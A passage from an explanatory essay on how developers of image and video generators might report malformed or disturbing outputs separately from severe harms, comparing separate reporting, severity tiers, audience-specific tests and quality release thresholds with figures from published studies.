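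Training a generator to avoid disturbing content could also make it depart from what users ask for. Stable Diffusion users often list things to avoid, such as "deformed", "disfigured" and "missing limb". A model trained to avoid everything on such a list might give two arms to a woman whom the user had described as having one. A filter that compares the picture with the request could avoid some of these errors, but it would have to recognize both what the user wanted and what went wrong.

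### Whether an uncounted problem gets fixed

Supporters of a disturbing-content category can reply that companies neglect what they don't measure. Ren and colleagues quote the computer scientist David Patterson's remark that "For better or worse, benchmarks shape a field." If malformed outputs don't count toward the safety score, a safety team may have no budget for them. A quality team that watches only average scores may not deal with the worst cases either.

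The reply is partly right. Artifacts have become rarer without a safety category, because customers dislike them and developers compete on quality. But that pressure comes mainly from people who use generators and can switch to a better one. It is weakest for young children, the audience people worry about most. A three-year-old who sees a bad clip on autoplay isn't a customer of the company that made the generator, and the person who posted the clip may be happy with the views.

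This is a good reason to count malformed outputs somewhere, but not to add them to the same total as abuse. In the invented example, a developer guided by the combined total would shift resources from severe harms to malformed hands. A developer can instead give each problem its own number, target and someone responsible for it.

### Ways to report malformed outputs

Developers could use several alternatives to a single violation rate, and could combine them.

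| Remedy | Result in the invented example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reporting | Severe harms rise from 0.2% to 0.4%; malformed outputs fall from 9% to 1% | Rare harms need large samples |
| Severity tiers, each with its own limit | If the limit on severe harms is 0.3%, the new model fails | Someone must define the tiers |
| Audience-specific tests | No result without knowing who will see the outputs | Expensive, with little evidence on young children |
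| Quality metric with a release threshold | If the limit on malformed outputs is 2%, the old model fails | Depends on detecting artifacts reliably |

**Separate reporting** takes the least work, since testers usually have the numbers already. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how unsafe training pictures affect generators, gives results for nine categories, none of which is disturbing content. As unsafe pictures rose from none to 9.6 percent of the training data, violent outputs rose from 4.98 to 7.11 percent and outputs showing weapons rose from 2.92 to 3.68 percent, a difference that a single total would have hidden.

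*UnsafeBench* offers a precedent for separating faulty images from the rest. Qu and colleagues labelled 2,786 of its 12,932 images as neither safe nor unsafe, mostly because they were blurry or contained unreadable text. Excluding these left 4,048 unsafe images out of 10,146, or 40 percent. Counting them as safe would have lowered the unsafe share to 31 percent, and counting them as unsafe would have raised it to 53 percent. Perhaps few of these images were disturbing, but the example shows that the unsafe share can change greatly with how testers classify images they might consider a nuisance.

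Separate figures for each category are less reliable when a category contains few outputs. The difference between 20 and 40 severe harms in 10,000 outputs is unlikely to be chance. With only 1,000 outputs, the same rates would give about 2 and 4, and that difference could easily be chance. Developers therefore need larger tests, or extra prompts aimed at the severe harms, to tell whether an update has made those harms more common.

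Severity tiers work best if a good result in one tier can't make up for a bad result in another. Testers then don't have to decide how many fused hands equal one abusive image. They can also put malformed outputs in different tiers. For example, a sixth finger could go in the lowest tier and a realistic infant with its face torn open in a higher one. But a small change in where a tier begins can determine whether a model passes, so a developer should publish the tier definitions with example pictures.

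**Audience-specific tests** would set separate limits for each product, using prompts similar to its users' requests. The tests should also cover how the product shows its clips, since the same generator would pose less risk if a parent checked the clips before playback.

**A quality metric with a release threshold** gives engineers a reason to fix artifacts without calling them unsafe. The threshold should apply to the number of badly malformed outputs, not to the average score. It can also be demanding. If a developer wants to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one clip in 1,000 is badly malformed, its testers would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen clips and find none, because

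(1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 0.05.

If they found even one, they would have to check more clips or improve the generator and start again. That is a lot of work for a general-purpose tool whose users can laugh at a bad clip and try again, but a modest amount for an app that will show millions of clips to toddlers.
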